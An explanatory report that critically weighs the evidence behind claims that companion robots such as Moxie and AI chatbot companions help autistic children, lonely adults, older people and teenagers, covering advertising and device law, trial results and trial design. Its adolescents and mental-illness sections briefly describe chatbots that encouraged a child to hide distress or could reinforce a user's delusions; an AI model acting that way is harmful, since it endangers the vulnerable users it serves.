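Moxie was a small blue robot for children aged 5 to 10, with an animated face and, in later versions, a language model that let it hold open-ended conversations. Its maker, Embodied, told parents on its homepage that regular play had been shown to "improve social skills by 71%". On its product page, Embodied claimed instead that 71 per cent of children had improved, which could be true even if each child improved only slightly. A 71 per cent improvement would raise a child's score from 80 to about 137.

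Embodied's *The Science Behind Moxie* gives the figures behind the claim. Fifty-one volunteer families had the robot for a month, and parents filled in the SRS and the Social Skills Improvement System. In social skills, 71 per cent of the children made "some" improvement and 50 per cent made "significant" improvement, which meant five points or more. Embodied defines "some" as one to four points, but the two percentages add up to more than 100, so the 71 per cent must include every child who gained at least one point.

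Parents' ratings vary even when a child has not changed. Standard scores on the Social Skills Improvement System have a standard deviation of 15 points. If Embodied used these scores, and two ratings of the same child correlate at 0.8, about 48 per cent of children would gain at least one point by chance and about 32 per cent would gain at least five. Embodied's percentages are higher, and fit an average gain of about five points, or a third of a standard deviation. Autistic people given a placebo in the pooled drug trials gained about the same amount (0.32 standard deviations).

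Parents also completed the questionnaires a month before Moxie arrived, so Embodied could have compared the month with the robot to the month without it. The page gives only the change during the month with Moxie.

An earlier study had the same gap. Hurst, Baynes and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie*, tested 12 pupils at a Los Angeles school, who had three 15-minute sessions a week for six weeks, run by a licensed therapist. Four of the six authors worked for Embodied. Scores improved significantly on four of six groups of questionnaire items, including emotion regulation and friendship skills. The researchers planned six weeks of ordinary care before the robot sessions and another assessment six weeks after them, but the published results compare only the baseline with the end of the sessions. They also list "relational speech", based on how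 often a child says "we" instead of "I", among the significant improvements, but their test statistic, −1.83 for ten children, corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.10.

Embodied cited "over 12,500 peer-reviewed articles" as strong evidence that robots help children improve social skills. Ramnauth and colleagues found 304 studies of autism robots. Embodied's footnotes include reviews by Diehl and colleagues and by Begum and colleagues, which both criticised the quality of this research.

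### What happened when Embodied closed

In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn. Moxie depended on the company's servers and would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Embodied's *Closing FAQs* offered no refunds for the $799 robot, though the company hoped to repay purchases from the previous 30 days if it found a buyer. It referred families still paying in instalments to their lenders. It also provided a letter for the children from the "Global Robotics Lab", the fictional organisation that had sent Moxie to learn about friendship.

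Parents posted videos of children crying and pleading with the robot. One parent quoted in Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026) wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed." Videos that spread widely tend to show the most upset children, so we can't use them to estimate how many were distressed or for how long. A psychologist interviewed for Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* expected the loss to be especially hard on autistic children, because changes of routine cause them great stress, and doubted that another robot would help.

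Former engineers then released OpenMoxie, free software that let a family run the robot from a home computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* explains that parents had to install an update before the servers shut down at the end of January 2025, and then set up the software without customer support. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's announcements and users' online reactions. They concluded that parents had to do the emotional and technical work of the shutdown, and recommended that makers design a robot's last interactions as carefully as its first.

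### Advertising law

*I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a paper on children's bonds with robots, says the industry operates in a "regulatory vacuum". That is largely true of shutdowns, but much less true of claims about benefits.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. For health claims, that basis must be "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022) covers apps and devices as well as pills, and sets a general expectation of randomised controlled trials in humans. Customer testimonials are not enough, and adding "may" or "helps" is unlikely to make an unsupported claim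 acceptable.

Embodied's homepage claim would be hard to defend under this standard, because its study had no control group and the 71 per cent was not the size of the improvement. RoboKind's claim about engagement is harder to judge, because the company had a study of engagement. But the FTC also considers what an advertisement implies, and a parent who reads that a robot engages children at 70 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for traditional therapy, could reasonably conclude that the robot works better as therapy.

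The FTC has applied the standard to autism claims before. In 2016 it accused LearningRx, a chain of brain-training centres, of claiming without adequate evidence that its programmes could improve conditions including autism and ADHD. The company settled for $200,000. But the FTC does not approve advertisements in advance, so a weak claim can run for years before anyone challenges it.

The agency's recent inquiries into AI have focused more on harm. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reports in *FTC issues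 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

### Wellness product or medical device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether a product counts as one depends largely on its intended use, which the FDA judges partly from the maker's claims. A product intended to diagnose or treat a condition is a device. The FDA does not apply its device requirements to low-risk products that promise only general well-being, such as relaxation or better sleep. The 2019 version of this wellness policy gives the claim that a computer game will "diagnose or treat autism" as an example of one the policy does not cover. A January 2026 revision relaxed the policy for some wearable sensors but kept the basic distinction.

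This gives companies a reason to word claims carefully. Embodied said that Moxie was "not a medical device" and promoted "general social, emotional, and cognitive development". But according to Heise, the Moxie website named children with autism, ADHD and anxiety disorders as likely to benefit, and cited "clinical studies". A company can't rely on a disclaimer if the rest of its advertising promises treatment.

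A maker that wants to claim its device treats a condition usually has to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Showing equivalence does not always require a clinical trial. In 2020 the FDA authorised EndeavorRx, a video game for children with ADHD. In its main trial, 348 children played either EndeavorRx or a different game. The EndeavorRx group improved more on a computer test of attention, but parents' ratings of symptoms improved about equally in both groups. So even an authorised product may have been shown to help only on a task much like the product itself.

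### Laws on companion chatbots

State laws on AI companions mostly regulate risk. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to keep sexual content from them. Neither law requires operators to show that their companions make users less lonely.

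Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. On its face, the law would bar an independent AI therapist even if an excellent trial showed that it helped patients.

| Rule | When it applies | Proof of benefit? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC advertising law | A company claims a benefit | Yes | Adequate evidence before making the claim |
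| FDA device law | The maker intends the product to diagnose or treat a condition | Usually | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an existing device |
| FDA wellness policy | A low-risk product promises only general well-being | No | None under device law |
| New York and California companion laws | A chatbot serves as a companion | No | Crisis procedures and disclosure |
| Illinois therapy law | A company offers therapy through AI | No | A licensed professional |

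California's definition of a companion chatbot would probably cover a robot like Moxie, which remembered its owner and chatted freely, but probably not a scripted robot like Milo. None of these state laws would have required Embodied to keep Moxie running or refund its customers.

### The makers' case

Makers of these products argue that families can't wait for perfect evidence. *An eerily human-like robot called Moxie is helping kids' mental health* (Khan, 2022) cites an estimate that 80 per cent of children lack access to help. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, told The Robot Report that the cost of therapy was "super-high" and that there were waiting lists. A family on such a list may have no alternative to a robot, so one that is only half as good as a therapist could still be worth having.

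Proof also takes a long time. DREAM's clinic trial began in March 2017, and its results came out in December 2025. By then, the maker of its robot was insolvent. Few start-ups could survive that long without sales. The FTC's general test for a reasonable basis partly allows for this, because its factors include the benefits of a truthful claim, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the consequences if the claim is false.

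This argument is stronger against device law than against advertising law. Device law can keep a treatment off the market until its maker has the evidence. Advertising law would have let Embodied sell Moxie as an entertaining robot from the first day. It restricts only the claim that the robot improves social skills, and that claim might persuade a worried parent to spend $799 or put off looking for other help.

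Embodied could also have gathered some evidence cheaply. It had more than 50 willing families and could have put a randomly chosen half of them on a one-month waiting list. A trial that small could detect only a fairly large benefit. A trial with 260 families, enough to detect an effect size of 0.35, would have needed about $208,000 worth of robots at the retail price, plus the cost of running the trial.

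At least one maker is studying its robot on a larger scale in homes, where families would use it. LuxAI, which makes QTrobot, is working with a research institute and a British university on a study of 69 families with young autistic children. The Luxembourg Institute of Health (2025) expects the study to finish by the end of 2026.

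## What have trials of AI companions shown for vulnerable people?

People usually feel less lonely after fifteen minutes with an AI companion. But trials lasting two weeks or more have not found that companions reduce loneliness more than playing word games or keeping a one-line diary. Few of these trials recruited people who were old, ill, autistic or very isolated, so there is least evidence about the people who might gain or lose most.

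Some studies survey people who already use companions, and can show who these users are and what they think of the product. Short experiments measure mood right after a chat. Only trials that follow people for weeks can show whether regular use changes the rest of their lives.

### What users report

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before starting the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and few used a companion app.

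Many users say AI companions help them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that about a fifth of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness. Those reviewers gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from the others. But people who found the app useless may have deleted it without writing a review.

Surveys of companion users' well-being have produced conflicting results. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion users reported higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely. It also cites research that links intensive use with lower well-being. Neither result shows whether the companion affected well-being, since a widower, for example, may download one because he is already lonely.

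Following the same people over time gives slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. Although the researchers corrected for this statistically, no correction can show what happened to the other 743. Drifting away from friends may also have led people both to talk to the app more and to feel worse.

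### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues ran the best-known experiments. In the first experiment, each person spent 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after. Another group talked to the chatbot but believed it was a person. The analysis covered 227 people.

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot, 7.1 with a person and 3.1 with YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among people who sat alone without a device. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot worked about as well as a person and better than YouTube.

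The figures don't firmly support either conclusion. The confidence interval for the difference between the chatbot and the person extends more than 6 points in each direction, a margin nearly as large as the benefit itself. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube was 3.7 points, and the published test statistics imply that this was not significant (*p* ≈ 0.12). The experiment does show that talking to a chatbot is better than doing nothing.

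A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested what makes a chat comforting. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with an assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional (*d* = 0.38 for the difference). People also felt much more "heard" by the companion. Both chatbots used the same language model, so this is good evidence that warmth matters in the moment.

In a week-long study by the same team, 314 people talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. The chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 points before each chat and 30.7 after it. The published results imply an average of about 36 for the comparison group, so chatbot users seem to have started each day's chat about as lonely as people without the chatbot. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and the chatbot's advantage did not grow.

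Hermann, a marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger, fairly describes *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* as the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". The relief is real and could matter to someone having a bad evening, but the paper's title suggests a more lasting effect.

### Trials lasting weeks

Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested a companion on 296 students in their first term, when many are lonely. For two weeks, the students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

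Sam did improve students' mood compared with the journal, and expressed more empathy than the human partners. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot doesn't let them do. A simpler explanation is that students with a human partner now knew one more person. These students were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community.

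People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score better on social health. If participants had only been asked whether Replika helped, the trial's results could have looked much more favourable.

Both trials could have missed a modest benefit. The first had about 100 students in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. For the Replika trial, with 155 people in the analysis, that threshold was about 0.45.

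Kirk and colleagues ran a much larger trial, in which the 2,028 adults from their survey talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and seemingly eager for a relationship. It also randomly assigned people to talk about personal matters or politics.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being). The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The estimated effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 standard deviations. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

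These narrow intervals are strong evidence that making a chatbot warmer does not improve mental health within a month. They are weaker evidence about whether to use a chatbot at all, because every version tested was an AI. The researchers also compared the daily users with 1,506 people who had a single conversation, but they had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

| Trial | People | Length and use | Compared with | Main result |
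|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | 1 week, 15 minutes a day | Rating loneliness only | About 5 points less lonely out of 100, straight after chats |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks, daily | Texting a student, or a journal | No better than the journal for loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks, 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Colder versions of the same AI | No significant difference in emotional or social health |

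The largest trial also shows that popularity is a poor guide to benefit. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person shows this pattern.

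Their term for this, "number needed to harm", overstates the finding. Feeling a little sadder when a chat ends is not an injury, and these people's mental health did not measurably worsen. The attachment is still a drawback if it takes up time and brings nothing in return.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI that many people cite. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked for OpenAI.

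On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or being in a study could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

People randomised to either voice ended up less lonely than people who typed, and those given personal topics ended up lonelier than those who chose freely. These differences were tiny, at most about 0.04 points on a four-point scale. The comparison of voice with text also adjusts for time spent chatting. The voices increased that time, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of randomisation.

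People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to chat. The analysis accounted for how lonely they were at the start, but not for what happened to them during the month. A woman whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot did her no harm.

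A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that time spent chatting causes loneliness. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 AI sites. Giving up AI reduced loneliness, but heavier daily users did not benefit more than lighter ones, as would be expected if long hours with ChatGPT made people lonely. People who had had an account for longer did benefit more.

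Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Participants also saw more people in person, and some said they asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as a recipe. General well-being did not change significantly.

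These results apply more to ordinary assistants than to companions, because 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Participants also knew which group they were in, and dropout was higher in the one-day group (26 per cent) than in the two-week group (14 per cent). Even if the estimate is accurate, the effect is far smaller than the social gain reported for autistic children who gave up the Qrobot penguin. The populations and measures differ, but the comparison is another reason to suspect that the effect reported in the Qrobot trial is too large.

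### A therapy chatbot is a different product

The most impressive results come from Therabot, a chatbot that psychologists and psychiatrists at Dartmouth College helped develop. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

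Depression symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average in the Therabot group, anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent, and concerns about weight and body image by 19 per cent, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). These percentages include any improvement that would have happened anyway, so they overstate Therabot's effect. The group's advantage over the waiting list was still large, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations depending on the condition.

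Unlike most robot trials, the Therabot trial measured how participants were doing outside the sessions, because depression questionnaires cover things like sleep, energy and concentration. But participants filled in the questionnaires themselves and knew whether they had Therabot. People on a waiting list may also be disappointed or delay looking for other help, which would make the treatment look better by comparison.

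Dartmouth also quotes one of the researchers, Nicholas Jacobson, calling the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial couldn't test this because it had no group treated by a human therapist. It also didn't show what happens when people lose the chatbot, because participants had access until the final assessment at eight weeks, although the team stopped prompting them to use it after four. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Jacobson and the lead author, Michael Heinz, have since founded a company to bring Therabot into use. Independent trials would therefore be especially useful.

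Even if Therabot works as well as these results suggest, that is little evidence about whether Replika or Character.AI helps people. The team trained Therabot on dialogues that experts had written or selected for therapy. Staff reviewed its conversations and were ready to step in if someone was in danger, and the app had a button to call a crisis line. Therabot was meant to reduce symptoms rather than to be good company, as companions are. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the researchers as saying that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

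People also liked Therabot. They used it for about six hours on average and often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. But people can use a companion just as much when it has none of Therabot's clinical design, so a buyer can't tell from heavy use which kind of product it is.

### Autistic teenagers and adults

There appears to be no controlled trial of an AI companion for autistic teenagers or adults. Tsapanou and colleagues included generative AI in their search for studies of autistic children, but all eight studies they selected used robots. They searched only one database, in May 2025, so they may have missed some work. Han and colleagues, who searched a year later, list language models among emerging tools for autism support. They note that there is limited evidence on such tools' long-term effects and on whether skills carry over to new situations.

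The closest thing to a trial of an AI companion is a trial of Noora, a tutor developed at Stanford University that uses a language model to teach empathetic replies. A user might read that a friend's dog has died, type a response, and get feedback on it. In this small randomised trial, autistic people aged 11 to 35 practised with ten such statements a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Their replies became more empathetic than those of a waiting-list group, and the improvement also appeared in samples of ordinary conversation.

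Measuring conversation with a person improves on scoring how a child behaves with a robot. But an empathetic reply is the same skill that Noora taught, and a short conversation sample can't show whether someone made a friend or got on better at work. The double empathy problem also applies, because Noora trains only one side of the conversation.

A tutor like this has a narrow task and tells users when they get it wrong. A companion that will discuss trains for three hours gives an autistic teenager no practice in noticing that a listener is bored, but it may give real comfort to a boy whose classmates mock his interest in trains. There is some evidence that an AI tutor can improve a conversational skill in autistic people. It is not known whether a companion brings them lasting comfort or changes their relationships with other people.

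### Isolated older people

Older people who live alone could be the best candidates for a companion. The student trial's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, told UBC that companions might be more valuable to them than to students, who have many chances to meet people. Her hypothesis is reasonable, but the trials so far can't confirm it.

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants. The average effect was 0.67 standard deviations in favour of the technology, but the confidence interval runs from a benefit of 2.57 to a harm of 1.23. The trials' results varied widely (*I*² = 89 per cent), and the analysis covered both conversational AI and robots. As with the 2026 pool of autism trials, the average is almost useless to someone deciding whether to buy such a product.

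New York State's Office for the Aging supplied hundreds of older people with ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that starts conversations, suggests activities and gives reminders. In 2023 the agency announced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness, which is the best-known figure for an AI companion. It also said that users interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day.

Taken literally, a 95 per cent reduction would cut a loneliness score of 40 out of 100 to 2. No trial of any companion has come close to that. The week of daily chats in the De Freitas study lowered scores by about 16 per cent, for a few hours at most. The figure more plausibly describes the share of users who said that ElliQ helped, like Moxie's 71 per cent, rather than how much their loneliness fell. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how lonely these people would have been without the robot. The 30 interactions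 a day are good evidence of engagement, though some may be routine requests, such as asking for the weather.

Studies of smart speakers have similar gaps. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI speaker were less lonely two months later. Participants chose how often to use it, and people who feel well may be more inclined to talk to a new device. In another study, 50 older people with chronic pain used a voice assistant twice a day for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell significantly in the group with an enhanced routine, but both groups had the assistant, so the study couldn't test whether having one helps.

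*Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found one study of AI, in which people aged 75 and over reported significantly less loneliness after using an Amazon Alexa speaker. The review also describes a parrot-shaped robot that hatches from an egg and grows up. Its users' loneliness scores differed significantly from a control group's, but if the control group had no new pet or activity, the difference could come from having something to look after. In the PARO trial, even a switched-off robot seal provided some of the benefit.

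A speaker can also help with things other than loneliness, which makes it harder to tell what caused any benefit. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that these systems differ in whether they talk, have a body, give reminders or suggest activities. If an 82-year-old feels better after a speaker reminds her to phone her sister, the call may be what helped.

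Many older users clearly engage with these devices, and many report comfort. Trials have not proven that the devices reduce loneliness over months or lead to more contact with people. If relatives visited less because they thought the device was keeping the user company, that would be a serious harm, and a questionnaire about how much the user likes the device would not reveal it.

### Adolescents

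Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70 per cent of American teenagers have used AI for companionship, but none of the companion chatbot trials described above set out to recruit schoolchildren. The students in the Canadian trial were the closest in age, and a companion did not make them less lonely.

Results from adults may not apply to teenagers, who are still learning how to make up after a quarrel. They may learn little about this from a companion that never takes offence, but they might also find it easier to rehearse an apology with a chatbot before trying it on a friend. A trial would have to measure friendships to show which effect is larger.

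The most serious reports concern suicide. Families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots contributed to the deaths of young users. Chat records can show that a chatbot encouraged a child to hide his distress or failed to direct him to help. That would be a dangerous failure whatever its effect, and a company should fix it without waiting for a clinical trial. But the records cannot show for certain whether the child would have lived without the chatbot, since unhappy teenagers are more likely to seek one out.

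Claims that AI companions save lives have the same weakness. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots may help prevent suicide. That research is based on a survey of students who used Replika. A student who says Replika stopped her from killing herself may be right, but she can't know what she would have done without it.

Trials of the present size also can't settle whether AI companions cause rare catastrophes. If regular use caused a catastrophe for one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people using a companion would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including even one case. With millions of users, the same risk would mean hundreds of catastrophes. The absence of deaths in the published trials is therefore only weak reassurance.

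Many adolescents use AI companions, but the evidence does not yet show whether companions help or harm the average teenager's life outside the chat. The reported deaths are still reason enough to look for rare harms.

### People with mental illness

Controlled evidence is strongest for people with depression, but it comes from therapy chatbots rather than companions. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In ten studies with 1,301 people, depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more than in the control groups (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). In eight studies with 1,161 people, the effect on anxiety was only 0.03 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excludes an average benefit above about 0.15.

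The anxiety result is hard to reconcile with Therabot's. A newer, more flexible chatbot may be better at treating anxiety. Therabot's trial, which used a waiting list for comparison, may also have found an unusually large effect, as small trials often do. Its 210 participants were split across three conditions, so each comparison included far fewer people.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested whether specialised design matters by randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. For someone who already has ChatGPT, a comparison with ChatGPT is more useful than one with a waiting list. But with about 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily miss a worthwhile advantage for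 the therapy chatbot.

There is no comparable evidence for AI companions. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* observes that research on companionship relies more on users' experiences and observed behaviour, while research on AI therapy uses randomised trials. Some of the newest studies are also very small. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction and its impact on loneliness* (Trylińska-Tekielska, Fijałkowski and colleagues, 2026), 19 psychology students chose whether to talk to a chatbot or a psychologist. Students who prefer a chatbot may differ in many ways from those who prefer a person, so even a large difference between the groups would have been hard to interpret.

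The risks may also be greater for people who are ill than for the general public. A companion that agrees with its user could reinforce a delusion, and one that is always available could help someone in a manic episode stay up all night. Kirk and colleagues take reports of mental health crises among users as a sign that vulnerable people can be harmed, even though their own trial found no average effect on mental health. Such reports are reason to investigate a risk, but they don't show how common it is. A person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness, and the conversation may then make the illness worse.

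*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users. But it says nobody has yet measured how often companions cause them in the whole population.

There is reasonable evidence that some therapy chatbots reduce symptoms in daily life for people with depression. The evidence on companions shows engagement and brief comfort in people who are mostly well. Even Heinz, whose trial had the best results, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care. His team watched for emergencies throughout the trial, a precaution that users of ordinary companions can't count on.

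## How should a claim that an AI companion helps be tested?

A session in DREAM's clinic trial lasted about six minutes, followed a script and had two adults in the room. People can talk to an AI companion at any hour about almost anything, usually with nobody else there to notice if they are upset. They also decide for themselves how much to talk. A trial of companions does avoid one problem that undermined the Dutch robot trial, in which a single therapist treated the whole robot group.

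People also choose AI companions for themselves, while adults usually chose the robots for children. People who keep using a companion mostly like it, so their experience is a poor guide to what it would do for anyone else. In a fair trial, researchers would recruit people who want a companion and randomly choose who gets one.

A scripted robot behaves much the same throughout a trial, but a company can replace the language model behind an AI companion overnight, and users may notice only that the companion seems different.

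In other respects, AI companions are easier to test than robots. An extra copy costs little, and the app can record every message. Robot trials were small partly because robots were expensive and needed operators. These constraints apply less to software, but many software trials are still small. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 trials of generative AI for medical purposes and found a median of 100 participants.

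Usage records are valuable because people's own reports can mislead. In the experiment that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, those who had stopped for two weeks later reported using it much less than those who had stopped for a day. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in messages or time in the account records that some participants shared.

The company owns these records, though, and may earn more the longer people keep using the companion. Embodied was paid $799 for a Moxie robot whether or not the child was still playing with it a year later, but a subscription business depends on users coming back. Heavy use can therefore look like success even if users gain nothing. Independent researchers should run the trial and receive the complete records, and they should treat time in the app as the dose, not as a benefit.

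### Stating the claim

Suppose a company advertises that its companion reduces loneliness in autistic teenagers. A testable version of the claim is that lonely autistic people aged 13 to 17 who can use the companion whenever they like for six months will be less lonely at the end than similar teenagers without it. The result would apply only to teenagers who are able to use the product, so if the companion works only by typing, the trial can't show whether it would help a boy who communicates by pointing at pictures.

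The researchers should publish their plan before the first teenager joins. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (SPIRIT-AI) covers such plans. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out CONSORT-AI, the counterpart for finished trials. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under one of these items, researchers should state what the AI is for and who will use it. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) have since updated the general checklist in *CONSORT 2025 statement*.

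These are standards for reporting, so a team can follow them perfectly and still run a weak trial, but they make the weakness easier to see.

### What the companion has to beat

The trial needs three groups of equal size. The first gets the companion. The second gets an app that is about as enjoyable but offers no companionship, such as word puzzles. The third gets no new app but can have the companion when the trial ends. All three keep whatever support they already have.

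If the companion group does better than the group with no app, having the companion helps. If it also does better than the puzzle group, the companionship is probably the reason. If it does better than the group with no app but no better than the puzzle group, the companion may still be worth having, but a family could get the same benefit from puzzles.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika shows how to match the two apps. Both groups typed on their own devices, and both the companion and the word games had game-like rewards and advertisements for a subscription. Both groups completed their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks later, so the games were a demanding comparison.

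Puzzles are a safer comparison for the companion than the same language model in a plain, businesslike style. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up ordinary AI assistants made people slightly less lonely. If assistants do make people a little lonelier, companion users could end up less lonely than assistant users even if the companion helped nobody.

Guingrich and Graziano also paid bonuses of up to $10 a week for regular use. The bonuses encourage people to use the companion, but the study then tests what happens when people are paid to chat. To find out how a companion affects teenagers in ordinary life, researchers should pay them for completing questionnaires and let them use the apps as much or as little as they like.

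Researchers can't stop everyone in the comparison groups from finding a companion elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI sites in participants' browsers and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Only 81 per cent of those who finished the two-week condition complied fully, and both checks could have missed a different chatbot used on a phone. If a fifth of the companion group never used the companion, and a fifth of the comparison group used another one that worked just as well, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as 0.12, and the trial would need almost three times as many people. Researchers should therefore ask teenagers in all three groups which AI products they use, and pay them the same whatever they answer.

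### Choosing the main outcome with autistic teenagers

The claim is about loneliness, so the main outcome has to be loneliness, which only the teenager can report. The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the obvious candidate because Guingrich and Graziano used it, as did Zhao and colleagues. It has 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone". A girl who has never had a close friend might answer that she never feels this way, because she has not lost anyone, and her score would then understate her loneliness.

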